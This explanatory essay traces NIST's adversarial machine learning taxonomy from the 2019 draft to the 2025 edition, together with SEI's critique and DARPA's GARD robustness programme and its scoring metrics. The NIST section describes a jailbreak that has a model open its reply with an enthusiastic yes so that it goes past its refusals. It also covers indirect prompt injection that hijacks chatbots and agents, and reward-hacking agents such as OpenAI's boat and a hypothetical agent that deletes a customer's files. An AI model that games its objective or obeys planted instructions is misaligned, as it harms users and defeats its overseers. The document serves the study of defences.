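The taxonomy's structure came from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. Under that guide, an organisation identifies the threats it faces, its vulnerabilities, the harm that could result if a threat exploited them, and how likely that harm is. Tabassi and colleagues turned threats into a branch on attacks, vulnerabilities into a branch on defences, and harm into a branch on consequences.

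| Branch | Division | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Target | The physical surroundings of a sensor, the digitised input, the model, or the physical action that follows |
| Attacks | Technique | In training: reading the data, or poisoning the data or the algorithm. Later: evasion, or "oracle" attacks that learn about the model from its answers |
| Attacks | Knowledge | Black-box, gray-box or white-box |
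| Defences | Against attacks on training | Encrypting data, rejecting examples that raise the error rate, and statistical methods that limit the effect of odd examples |
| Defences | Against attacks on the trained model | Six ways to make a model harder to fool, random noise that protects individual records, and computing on encrypted data |
| Consequences | Integrity | Lower confidence in the right answer, or a wrong answer |
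| Consequences | Availability | A model too slow or too hard to reach to be of use |
| Consequences | Confidentiality | Leaked details of the model or its data, including personal information |

Earlier taxonomies had treated consequences as part of what the attacker intends. Tabassi and colleagues gave them a separate branch, because the result of an attack depends on the defences in place and may not be what the attacker wanted. Someone trying to copy a model by sending it thousands of queries may only slow it down for other users.

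They did not estimate likelihood, the remaining part of the risk guide, because they expected risk to depend heavily on where an organisation uses a model. That is probably true, but it left readers with a list of possible harms and no way to rank them.

Tabassi and colleagues were candid about the limits of defences. Gradient masking, for example, trains a model so that small changes to an input barely alter its output, which gives an attacker little guidance on how to change the input. But an attacker can get round this by training an unmasked substitute on the model's answers and using the substitute to prepare adversarial examples.

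### Malevolent intentions

According to Tabassi and colleagues, the security of machine learning consists of defences against attacks launched by adversaries "with malevolent intentions". They accept that "unintentional factors, such as design flaws or data biases" can also harm a learning system, but because these are not intentional attacks, they fall outside "the scope of security addressed by the literature on AML" (adversarial machine learning).

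This was a largely accurate description of the literature. Every category in the Berkeley group's 2006 framework had assumed an adversary. But NIST meant the draft to inform future standards and best practices, so by describing what researchers had studied, NIST was also proposing what practitioners should cover.

Intent to harm is a poor test of whether something is an attack, even for the field's own cases. Of the seven case studies that MITRE published with the Threat Matrix, only the one on Tay involved people who meant harm, but MITRE catalogued most of the others as attacks too.

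Excluding design flaws is also awkward, because attacks usually exploit them. For example, a road-sign reader that misreads a slightly altered stop sign had that flaw before anyone altered the sign.

The glossary does not quite match the introduction. It defines an adversary as "the agent who conducts or intends to conduct detrimental activities". Because of the word "or", a careless employee who corrupts the training data would qualify, even without malevolent intentions.

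The glossary defines an attack as "action targeting a learning system to cause malfunction". This leaves out some attacks in the draft's own hierarchy. A rival who copies a model by querying it causes no malfunction, because the model still answers every query correctly. The definition cites the 2006 Berkeley paper, and Huang and colleagues did not add privacy to the list of violations until 2011, which may explain the gap.

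Tabassi and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, the method used to train OpenAI's boat, as learning a "reward-based policy" for acting in an environment. They devote one line to the effect of an integrity violation on such a system, writing that it may cause the agent "to act unintelligently or with degraded performance in its environment".

That describes the boat's visible failure fairly well, at least if the boat is judged by the race and not by its score. But the glossary defines an integrity violation as inducing an output or behaviour "of the adversary's choosing", and nobody chose the boat's behaviour in the lagoon.

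The glossary defines two attacks specific to reinforcement learning. In an enchanting attack, the adversary uses a model to predict the agent's future states and a planning algorithm to work out the actions that will lure the agent to a chosen state. In a strategically timed attack, the adversary interferes at only a few moments, to change the agent's behaviour without being detected. In both, an outsider interferes with the agent, and neither entry covers the case where the designers chose the wrong reward.

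### The winter hat

The draft's deadline for comments was 16 December 2019, but NIST (2019) gives it as 30 January 2020, so the agency presumably extended it. In January, April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) sent a detailed reply. Spring later spoke to Dark Reading about the Threat Matrix, in which SEI was a partner.

SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* mainly argues that a system can be secure only relative to a security policy, which states what that particular system must protect. NIST's existing publications defined "security policy", but the draft's glossary did not include it.

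Galyardt and her colleagues explain this with a model that counts the people in each frame of a video. Its logging feature, which staff can turn on or off, saves a small picture each time the model counts someone.

One organisation uses the model at a guarded door, where its policy requires people to present a badge and type in a PIN before entering. The camera adds a check because it can detect two people walking through on one badge. The organisation leaves logging on because saved pictures help it audit the door.

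A pharmacy chain uses the same model to count customers in line so it can plan staffing. Anyone may enter the shop, but the chain's policy allows only authorised staff to see the count and forbids anyone from learning who was in the queue. Saved pictures would reveal who was there, so the policy requires logging to be off. Logging, which improves security at the door, is therefore a violation in the shop.

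Suppose the model often fails to detect people in winter hats. At the door, this is a security risk, because an intruder could put on a hat and follow an employee inside. In the shop, the count is too low, so branches in cold regions may look quieter than branches in warm ones. That is a problem for the business, but nobody has seen the count without permission or learned a customer's identity. SEI calls this a matter of robustness, which here means how reliably the model works in varied conditions.

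If someone uses published research to design a hat that fools this particular model, the hat leads to a security violation at the door. SEI argues that in the shop even this hat is only a robustness concern, because the policy still protects the same things and the hat exposes none of them. The wearer's intentions "are not what makes an outcome a security violation".

The table applies both tests to the hats and adds a case SEI leaves implicit, in which a person without a badge absent-mindedly follows a colleague through the door.

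| Undetected person | Draft's test: did someone mean harm? | SEI's test: did the failure break the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent-minded visitor in an ordinary hat, at the door | Out of scope | Security violation |
| Intruder in a specially designed hat, at the door | Attack | Security violation |
| Customer in an ordinary hat, in the shop | Out of scope | Robustness problem |
| Troublemaker in a specially designed hat, in the shop | Attack | Robustness problem |

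The tests give different results for the absent-minded visitor and the troublemaker in the shop. SEI's test seems clearly better for the visitor, because an unauthorised person is inside the building and the guards have to respond before they know why the person is there.

SEI made a related point about the word "attacker", which one NIST publication defines in a way that requires knowing the person's intent. SEI preferred NIST's older definition of an adversary, an entity that lacks authorisation or works to defeat protections. Defenders set the authorisations and protections, so they can usually find out whether someone breached them. Under that definition, Microsoft's responders would not have had to establish intent before using their procedures.

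SEI still kept intention in its definition of an attack, which it took from an internet standards document: an intentional act that tries to violate a system's policy. On SEI's account, the policy determines whether there was a violation, so a violation can occur without an attack, and not every attack causes one.

The troublemaker in the shop is a harder case. If a rival paid people to wear such hats so that the chain would understaff its branches, the chain would reasonably call it sabotage. SEI could reply that the chain should then add the accuracy of the count to its policy. That would work, but an undetected ordinary hat would then violate the policy too. The policy test lets the system's owner decide what deserves protection, so it is only as good as the owner's foresight. The comments do not address whether a policy could also cover the objective a system pursues, which matters for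 reward hacking.

### Too much classification, too little shared vocabulary

Tabassi and colleagues had acknowledged that most research concerned supervised learning, typically image classifiers. SEI objected that their definitions assumed supervised learning. They wrote, for example, that poisoning "aims to increase the number of misclassified samples". This excludes an attacker who corrupts the data of a system that sorts unlabelled items into groups, because such a system has no labels to get wrong.

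The draft defined an adversarial example as an input that makes a model give an incorrect answer after a "worst-case" change. SEI asked how "worst" was measured and whether such examples could also appear in training data. Other entries, such as those for transferability and attack detectors, relied on this definition, so they were just as narrow. The glossary also defined ensemble learning as a classification method, although combining models is equally useful for predicting a number.

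SEI thought that an organisation using another kind of learning might underestimate its risk, since the definitions would not prompt it to consider attacks on its own system. SEI suggested marking the gaps openly so that researchers could work on them.

Galyardt and her colleagues also thought the draft described machine learning in the laboratory more than in working systems. The draft dealt with training data and test inputs, but they identified six datasets in the life of a deployed model, including the benchmark data that staff use to check that it still works. An attacker who tampered with the benchmark could make a working model seem to be failing, so that the owner wastes money retraining it, or make a failing model seem to work, so that people go on trusting it.

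SEI classified the wasted retraining as a "confidence reduction" attack under the draft and found no label for the false reassurance. The "confidence reduction" label fits only loosely, because the draft uses it for lowering a model's confidence in a prediction, whereas here the owner loses confidence in the model.

NIST's draft also conflicted with the agency's existing security vocabulary. SEI compared the two and recommended a mapping between them. Some of the conflicts were mostly an inconvenience. Network engineers already used "poisoning" for a different kind of attack, and "technique" had different meanings in the draft and in MITRE's ATT&CK, although most of the draft's authors worked for MITRE.

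Other conflicts affected the draft's scope. US law defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", while an integrity violation in the draft meant making a model behave as an adversary wanted. SEI also questioned the draft's treatment of privacy as a kind of confidentiality, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights treats privacy as a right, which countries interpret differently.

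The conflict over what counts as a threat or an incident matters most for accidents. In the government definition that SEI quotes, a threat is "any circumstance or event" that could harm an organisation through an information system. A security incident is an occurrence that endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability, or that violates a security policy. Neither definition requires an attacker. Tabassi and colleagues quoted a definition of resilience that covers recovery from accidents, but they defined machine learning threats by the types of attack.

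The requirement of malice therefore came from the literature on adversarial machine learning, not from NIST's existing definition of cybersecurity. NIST's broader cybersecurity terms would still have covered only some accidents. A fault that exposed customers' records would have counted as an incident, but a system that pursued the wrong goal without exposing any records might not have.

### The replacement of the draft

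NISTIR 8269 was still a draft while Microsoft and MITRE built their catalogues, and NIST withdrew it on 8 March 2023 without finalising it. On the same day, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST's computer security division published the draft of its successor, NIST AI 100-2 (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). They thanked SEI, among others, for comments.

Oprea and Vassilev dropped the three branches and classified attacks by the stage of learning and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published the final version in January 2024 and added large language models to its keywords.

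Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published a new edition in March. The co-authors included Hyrum Anderson, who had described Microsoft's Azure exercise to Dark Reading, and staff of the British and American government institutes for AI safety and security. The table compares the scope exclusions stated in three of the documents.

| Document | What it leaves out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
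| Draft of October 2019 | "design flaws or data biases" | They are unintentional, and the literature does not treat them as security |
| Draft of March 2023 | "design and implementation flaws and data or algorithm biases" | They are not intentional attacks, even if an adversary might exploit them |
| Edition of March 2025 | "flaws that cause failures outside the context of adversarial use" | Neither the literature nor the taxonomy covers them |

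Oprea and Vassilev admitted in 2023 that an adversary might exploit an unintentional flaw, but they still left such flaws out of scope. The 2025 wording is better. The executive summary keeps the phrase "malicious manipulations", but it drops the 2023 draft's phrase about attacks "launched with malevolent intent" and no longer uses motive to distinguish attacks from flaws. A flaw is now in scope when someone uses the system adversarially, which a friendly red team also does. The sentence on excluded failures now gives inaccuracy as its example and no longer mentions bias.

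The absent-minded visitor in the winter hat and a reward-hacking agent would both remain out of scope in 2025, because in neither case did anybody use the system adversarially. NIST widened the range of people whose actions count as attacks, but it still required somebody to act against the system.

### "Misaligned outputs" and hijacked agents

The 2025 edition's index of attacks on generative AI does include an entry for Misaligned Outputs (NISTAML.027). The entry refers readers to indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows planted instructions. A chatbot might then summarise a source wrongly or recommend a fraudulent product. The output is misaligned because it serves the attacker, and the system would presumably have behaved well without the planted instructions.

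The new definition of an integrity violation comes closer to the alignment problem. Vassilev and colleagues define it as "an AI system being forced to misperform against its intended objectives", with results that align with the attacker's objective. OpenAI's boat misperformed against its intended objective, but nobody forced it to, and the result served no attacker.

Alignment otherwise appears in the taxonomy mainly as a defence that attackers try to defeat. Developers train language models on human ratings so that they refuse harmful requests. One way around the refusals exploits the model's competing objectives of following instructions and refusing dangerous ones. The attacker tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes, and once it has done so, it is more likely to continue with the forbidden content.

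The conflict between the model's two objectives is a problem with what it has learned to do, and it exists whether or not anyone exploits it. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. They draw a lesson about attackers from this, but a designer might equally worry that an ordinary user could hit on such a prompt by chance.

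The taxonomy treats agents as possible victims of attack. A short section warns that an attacker who controls any of the text an agent reads may be able to make it run malicious code or leak data. Neither this section nor the glossary describes an agent that causes harm without outside interference. The glossary defines an agent as software that takes self-directed actions toward an "externally-specified goal", and has no term for an agent that pursues a different goal.

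These omissions have practical effects. According to conference slides by Vassilev, the index lets readers refer to individual attacks precisely and should help companies build products that check compliance. A company could build a check for NISTAML.027, but reward hacking has no number in the index. NIST announced the new edition as guidelines on "Mitigating Cyberattacks Against AI", which fairly describes its contents.

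Near the end of their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write that organisations should identify whether any AI security concerns fall outside both adversarial machine learning and conventional cybersecurity. They also note that resistance to attacks is neither a complete solution to AI safety nor merely a part of it, and they leave the relationship between the two for further work.

### Which of SEI's objections NIST met

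Of SEI's complaints, the one about classification was the most fully addressed in later versions. The stated scope of the 2023 draft included attacks on all viable learning methods. In the 2025 version, an adversarial example could cause "misclassification or misbehavior", poisoning meant any interference by an adversary during training, and ensemble learning meant combining several models' predictions. SEI's comments may have prompted some of these changes, but Oprea and Vassilev also had three more years of research to draw on and new kinds of models to describe.

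Vassilev and colleagues write that different communities use different terms and that it is important to bridge the differences. But their glossary lacks the mapping to NIST's cybersecurity definitions that SEI had asked for. The 2019 draft had treated privacy as part of confidentiality, while the 2025 edition classifies the theft of a company's model under privacy. Vassilev and colleagues knew that security staff would normally call this a breach of confidentiality, and explained that their own field tended to say privacy.

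The 2025 edition also describes more of a working system, including suppliers, outside data and monitoring after release. It treats attacks on the computers that run a model as a matter for conventional cybersecurity. The index still has no entry for SEI's attacker who tampers with benchmark data.

The glossary still has no entry for a security policy. NIST also dropped its definitions of "attack" and "adversary", which ended the conflict over those terms. Yet something like SEI's idea entered the taxonomy through a new attacker goal called misuse enablement, which means getting around the technical restrictions that an owner places on a generative model, such as a refusal to help with weapons. Vassilev and colleagues say that the taxonomy does not need to specify which misuse a developer wants to prevent. An answer that breaches one company's restrictions may be acceptable at another, just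 as the camera's logging feature was acceptable at the door but forbidden in the shop.

NIST departed most directly from the requirement of an attacker in January 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists three kinds of risk from the models inside agents. The two familiar ones are attacks on a model during training or use and deliberately planted backdoors.

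The third is that "uncompromised models" may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's examples are models that pursue misaligned objectives or engage in specification gaming, also called reward hacking. NIST therefore counts a system's own objectives as a possible source of security risk, even with no adversary involved. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the agency received more than 80 substantive comments.

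A request for information shows only what the agency's staff wanted to ask about and does not change the taxonomy. The request keeps the three traditional properties as the test of harm. An agent that deletes a customer's files to finish a task sooner would meet that test, because the customer loses the files. OpenAI's boat probably would not, since it harmed no data and kept no one from using the game.

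## DARPA's GARD programme and how it measured robustness

NIST's draft of October 2019 described defences and how attackers get round them. Earlier that year DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had begun looking for better defences. Its programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), paid some teams to build them and others to test them.

DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) announced GARD on 6 February. Hava Siegelmann, its first manager, said that people had "rushed ahead" with machine learning and paid little attention to its weaknesses. DARPA's example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, which would make the car speed up at the junction. Siegelmann wanted machine learning to be "safe and incapable of being deceived".

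DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), followed six days later and was less hopeful about the field. Researchers kept finding attacks that got past each new defence, and some theoretical work suggested that deep neural networks would always be open to attack. The most promising defence was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered in the worst way they can find within a fixed limit. For example, a model trained with a small limit on how much each pixel may change should resist any attack within that limit, but it may not resist an attacker who covers a few pixels with a sticker and leaves the rest alone. DARPA also noted that adversarial training was slow.

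The agency therefore asked for defences against whole classes of attack, and said it would not fund research aimed only at specific ones.

### Separate teams for defences and tests

GARD had three aims: a theory of what makes learning systems vulnerable, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and a testbed that measures those defences in realistic scenarios. DARPA planned 48 months of work in three phases.

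| Phase | Length | Systems under test | What attackers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One sensor, such as a single camera or microphone | Published attacks, including poisoning |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors of one kind, such as two cameras | Black-box attacks, more resources, and combinations of attacks |
| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds of sensor together, such as sound and video, and defences that adapt | White-box attacks and still more resources |

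Every team building defences had to work on still images, the subject of most existing research, and on audio, video or both. In each phase at least one test had to involve the physical world, since a sticker on a real sign can get past a defence that protects only the digital image. The agency also wanted tests of "blind" attacks, in which the attacker knows little about the model and cannot query it. Such an attacker has to develop the attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the real one, so hiding the real model does not prevent it.

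DARPA let organisations bid to build both the defences and the testbed, but it would not let one organisation win both because it wanted objective results. A separate government evaluator would design the scenarios and run the tests. This was a sensible precaution, because researchers can easily test a defence too gently without meaning to. In 2013, for example, Šrndić and Laskov reported that a nonlinear classifier was robust, but a better attack soon overcame it.

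Another rule made the tests less severe: GARD's teams could use only published attacks, and developing new ones was out of scope. The testbed team would add attacks as other researchers published them, and adapt them to each scenario. This kept the money on defence, where the agency thought the field was weakest, and gave every team the same attacks to defend against. But a good score showed resistance only to attacks already in the literature, not to new ones that a real adversary would have no reason to publish before using.

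Siegelmann left DARPA unexpectedly, and Bruce Draper, a computer-vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over shortly before work began. In an interview for the Open Source Initiative podcast *How to secure AI systems*, he dated the first academic papers on adversarial AI to around 2015. The first attacks on spam filters came more than ten years earlier, but his date is about right for computer vision, which may help explain why GARD began with images.

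### How the two scores worked

Suppose a model labels photographs. GARD's two scores compare four measurements of its accuracy:

- N is its accuracy when nobody attacks it and it has no defence.
- P is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is its accuracy under attack with an existing, baseline defence.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The scores are the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

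DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers, so a perfect defence scores 1. DIBD compares that recovery with the baseline defence's, so a score above 1 is an improvement. Both measure how well a defence restores N, which assumes that the system behaves correctly when nobody is attacking it.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.90 without an attack (N), 0.10 under attack (P), 0.30 under attack with the baseline defence (B) and 0.40 under attack with a new defence (M). The attack lowers accuracy by 0.80 and the new defence recovers 0.30 of that, so DFOM = 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. The baseline recovers 0.20, so DIBD = 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The new defence would meet the first-phase goals for images, which were 0.3 and 1.3, although the defended model would still misclassify 60 per cent of images under attack.

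DARPA set the following goals, each of which a defence had to exceed.

| Phase | DFOM, every kind of input | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The DFOM goals rise steeply. In the example, M has to exceed 0.34 in the first phase, 0.66 in the second, and 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.86 in the third. Meeting the third goal means that an attacker can lower the model's score by less than four percentage points. A defence that met it against strong attacks would come close to solving the problem.

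The DIBD goals are harder to interpret. Dividing the top and bottom of the DIBD formula by N − P shows that DIBD is the new defence's DFOM divided by the baseline's DFOM. In the example, the new defence's DFOM is 0.375 and the baseline's is 0.25, so DIBD is again 1.5. Since a perfect defence has a DFOM of 1, the highest possible DIBD is 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM, or 4 in this example.

For sound and video the final goal was a DIBD above 100. Even a perfect defence can reach this only if the baseline recovers less than 1 per cent of the lost accuracy. With N = 0.90 and P = 0.10, B would have to be below 0.108. DARPA noted that nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio system, or a defence against one, so it may have expected baselines that weak.

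DIBD is also unstable when the baseline is weak. With M at 0.40 and P at 0.10, a baseline B of 0.11 gives a DIBD of 30, while a B of 0.12 gives 15. DARPA preferred DIBD for comparing results across scenarios, reasoning that the baseline already reflects how hard each scenario is to defend. That works when the baseline recovers a fair amount of accuracy, but when it recovers almost none, small errors in measuring B can affect DIBD more than the new defence's performance does.

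DARPA allowed for random variation by requiring the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of scores from random samples of inputs. It probably meant that nine samples in ten should reach the target, though the literal wording would let a defence pass if only its best tenth did.

Neither formula includes the defended model's accuracy when it is not under attack, although defences often reduce that accuracy and most systems are not under attack most of the time. In its call, DARPA did ask for other measurements, including computing time, energy use, and how many queries or poisoned examples an attack needed. It intended to judge the scores alongside these measurements, because a defence could meet its goals and still need too much computing time or energy to be practical.

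### Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and APRICOT

DARPA released GARD's tools to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). The testbed, Armory, came from the company Two Six Technologies. A tester writes a configuration file that names a model, a dataset, an attack and a defence. Armory then runs the combination in a container, a sealed package of software that behaves the same way on any computer, so other people can repeat the test exactly. According to the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, the developers made attacks and defences interchangeable by writing them to a single standard.

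That standard came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), IBM's free library of attacks and defences, which predated GARD. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper said the programme "made it better". He told the Open Source Initiative that ART was for developers, who could use it to attack their own models and add current defences, while Armory was for people testing finished systems, including ones their organisation had bought. ART also covers model extraction and membership inference, which GARD did not study.

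MITRE contributed datasets. The best known is APRICOT, which contains more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes with a printed adversarial patch in them. Each patch is meant to make an object detector (a model that finds and labels objects in an image) report an object that isn't there. The patches target ten kinds of object and three detector designs.

APRICOT's photographs are fixed, so they test a defence only against patches designed before the defence existed. Armory's *Scenarios*, the documentation for GARD's tests, describes a later dataset, Dynamic APRICOT, whose photographs show green screens in place of patches and come with a record of the lighting. A tester can therefore design a new patch for each defence and insert it so that it looks printed. The 2021 release attributes a feature for projecting things in 3D to APRICOT itself, but that sounds more like the dynamic version.

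Google contributed a set of "test dummies", defences with known flaws that users practise finding. Draper compared the release to cryptography, where specialists publish their methods so that others can try to break them. He told the Open Source Initiative that Silicon Valley had done little work on defences because most commercial AI, such as film recommendation, was not critical to safety. He worried more about self-driving cars, because an enemy could bring a city full of them to a halt without touching anything the military owned.

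### One scenario from threat model to score

One of the first scenarios, from June 2020, uses a model that sorts overhead images into 45 types of scene. An operator checks its output occasionally or not at all. Armory defines two possible aims for the attacker. An attacker who wants to hide something can use any wrong label, while one who wants to waste the operator's attention needs a particular wrong label that makes a dull scene look interesting.

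The attacker works offline and must find a single alteration that fools the model on many images. This imitates a physical attack, in which the attacker cannot redesign a pattern for every photograph. The alteration must not be obvious at a quick glance, but Armory leaves the exact limit to the tester's judgement. A patch may cover up to a quarter of the image. The scenario calls for black-box attacks, white-box attacks and adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. It introduced white-box attacks earlier than DARPA had planned, which was in the third phase.

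The baseline defence is JPEG compression, the usual way to reduce the file size of photographs. It discards fine detail that people barely notice, and subtle alterations consist largely of such detail.

| Condition | Undefended model | Model with JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93% | 92% |
| One subtle alteration applied to every image | 6% | 40% |
| Patch | 23% | 21% |

For the subtle alteration, N = 0.93, P = 0.06 and B = 0.40. The baseline's DFOM is 0.34/0.87, or about 0.39, so it would have passed GARD's first DFOM goal. It would have failed on DIBD, because a baseline's DIBD is always 1. The next table shows the accuracy a new defence would have needed under this attack to meet each of the image goals.

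| Phase | Accuracy needed for DFOM | Accuracy needed for DIBD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 74% |
| 3 | 89% | 108% |

The final goal was impossible with this baseline, because it would have required a defence to be right 108 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent is probably too high, however, because Armory prepared the altered images on the undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. An attacker who knew about the compression could search for an alteration that survives it, which would lower B. The same applies to M, so a score for a new defence means little unless the attacker has had the chance to adapt to it. In its call, DARPA had also suggested a stronger baseline, adversarial training, which might have made the DIBD goals even harder to reach.

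The patch shows another fault in DIBD. Compression made the model slightly worse, so B − P is −0.02, and DIBD would rank a helpful defence below a harmful one. A new defence that raised accuracy from 23 to 50 per cent would have a DIBD of −13.5, while one that lowered it to 15 per cent would have a DIBD of 4, above the final goal of 3. An evaluator who also looked at DFOM would not be misled, because the second defence's DFOM would be negative.

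### Video, and systems with two sensors

The video goal of 100 was out of reach in one scenario, in which a model recognises human actions in short clips and the attacker adds a border around the frame. Armory tested 100 clips. The undefended model was right on 92 per cent of them without an attack and on none with it. With the baseline defence, video compression, accuracy under attack was 3 per cent against the narrowest border, 1 per cent against a wider one and zero against the widest. A defence that fully restored the 92 per cent accuracy would therefore have had a DIBD of about 31 against the narrowest border and 92 against the wider one. Against the widest, the formula divides by zero.

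In any test of 100 clips, if the baseline rescues even one clip, B − P is at least 0.01. Since M − P cannot exceed 1, DIBD cannot exceed 100. The goal was to exceed 100, so the test was too small to show that anyone had met it.

Against a different attack, which slightly alters the video's frames, the same compression raised accuracy from zero to 81 per cent at the mildest setting, but only to 23 per cent at a setting about four times as strong. A defence that looks excellent against one attack may do nothing against another, as the agency had complained in its call.

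Compression also made some systems less accurate. In a scenario with satellite images, JPEG compression lowered an object detector's score by 18 per cent, from 0.284 to 0.232, when there was no attack. Against the largest patches of one type, it raised the score only from 0.076 to 0.092. In a speech-recognition scenario, the system made more mistakes under several of the attacks with MP3 compression than with no defence.

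The later phases rested on the assumption that a second sensor would help, and the results on this were mixed. In one scenario, a detector had to find vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in synthetic driving scenes with a patch placed in each. With colour images alone, a small patch cut the detector's score from 0.43 to 0.19, mainly by increasing false detections from 0.8 to 7.6 per image. The share of real objects that the detector missed hardly changed. When the detector also had depth information, its score fell only from 0.51 to 0.48.

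In another scenario, a model that combined radar and optical images to classify areas by local climate was right 58 per cent of the time. A patch covering 5 per cent of either the radar or the optical image reduced its accuracy to zero, and compression restored none of it. Adding a second sensor therefore does not guarantee protection, since an attacker who controlled only one input could defeat this model. This result and the driving test do not establish when a second sensor does protect a system, because the tasks and models differed and the driving test used only ten images.

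Armory also includes a poisoning scenario, in which a model that classifies German traffic signs must keep learning from data supplied by people its owner does not fully trust. The attacker plants a backdoor by marking some of the training images and giving them a false label. A common defence filters out suspicious training images, but it may also remove unusual clean ones. The scenario therefore measures whether the filter removes some groups of clean images more than others. This is one of the few GARD tests that recorded harm a defence itself might do.

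### What DARPA excluded

The call for proposals lists six subjects as out of scope.

| Excluded subject | DARPA's reason |
|---|---|
| Data theft, privacy and model inversion | GARD concerned attacks that make a model behave incorrectly by manipulating its inputs |
| Game theory, AI strategy, agent models and the general use of AI in adversarial settings | These are broad problems that belong in other programmes |
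| General robustness to noise | An attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance |
| Ordinary cybersecurity of systems that use machine learning | GARD concerned weaknesses that come from the model itself |
| Attacks on military or other government systems, and work on military datasets | GARD was basic research |
| Methods that only detect attacks | Detection may help a defence but does not fully solve the problem |

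DARPA's stated reason for excluding noise was sound, since Szegedy's group had shown that random noise misses flaws that a deliberate search finds. Deliberate attacks and accidental changes overlap as problems, because a model that is right for every change up to a certain size is also right for accidental changes within that limit. But fog and bad lighting usually alter an image far more than a subtle attack does. Elsewhere in the call, DARPA wrote that it wanted systems to withstand the disturbances of real-world operation, which is hard to reconcile with excluding noise.

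GARD excluded ordinary cybersecurity, which made it less useful to the security teams that Microsoft and MITRE were trying to reach. In Microsoft's Azure exercise, GARD would have studied only the two evasion steps and assumed the ordinary theft that made them possible. That assumption is reasonable in research on defences, but it does not help an organisation decide whether to spend first on a more robust model or on stronger passwords.

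About two years into the programme, Draper explained to Federal News Network how attacks on a model's inputs differ from conventional intrusions. An intruder needs a route to the computer, usually over a network, but an attacker can fool a model on a system with no network connection by changing what its camera sees. He called these attacks "camouflage for machines". He added that MITRE's list of known cases was short and mostly mischief. GARD was therefore preparing for attacks it expected, with few real ones to learn from.

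DARPA generally excluded models of agents but allowed bidders to study how to defend systems that use reinforcement learning or act with considerable autonomy. The agent in such a study is the target of an attack. When the Open Source Initiative asked about dangerous uses of AI, Draper said that GARD was about adversaries who stop a system doing what it is supposed to do, and that where to use systems that "behave as advertised" was a question for regulators and policy experts.

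### What the programme produced

DARPA does not appear to have published DFOM or DIBD scores for any team, or a final report that compares the results with the goals. Its programme page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists the aims and tools. The public record therefore does not show whether any defence reached 0.95, or even whether the teams met the easier first-phase goals.

The fullest official claim for GARD came in March 2024, as the programme was ending, when Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran it, said it had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). He said the agency had given some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department. A state-of-the-art defence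 need only beat the alternatives, and in a field where those recover a few per cent of lost accuracy, it could still fail most of the time. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025.

Despite the word "guaranteeing" in the programme's name, Draper's expectations were more modest than Siegelmann's "incapable of being deceived". As manager in 2023, the programme's last full year, he told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think anyone could devise a single defence that would stay perfect forever, since nobody had managed it in conventional security either. He hoped instead that developers would share a common toolkit, so that a new defence could reach all of them quickly after each new attack, which is how antivirus software works.

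He also said that theory was behind practice, with "a long way to go". Cryptographers can say roughly how much protection a longer key adds, and he said that adversarial machine learning had nothing equivalent. The University of Maryland had won $3.1 million from GARD, and UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* says that one aim was to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not succeed. Such a proof does not cover attacks outside its assumptions.

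The defence teams left work that others can check. One team, led by Intel with the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on coherence, which is whether the parts of a scene fit together in space, time and meaning. For example, an object that looks like a bus in one frame of a video and is gone in the next is probably not a bus. Intel Labs has published the team's code and trained models, so an outsider could run them against newer attacks and calculate the scores that DARPA did not release.

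The testbed is the clearest success of the three aims. Anyone can use it, and it ran for several rounds. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* lists a version prepared for "Eval 7" and another from October 2023. Other researchers took it up while the programme was still running. *Segment and Complete* (2021), a paper on defending object detectors by finding adversarial patches, cites both Armory and APRICOT.

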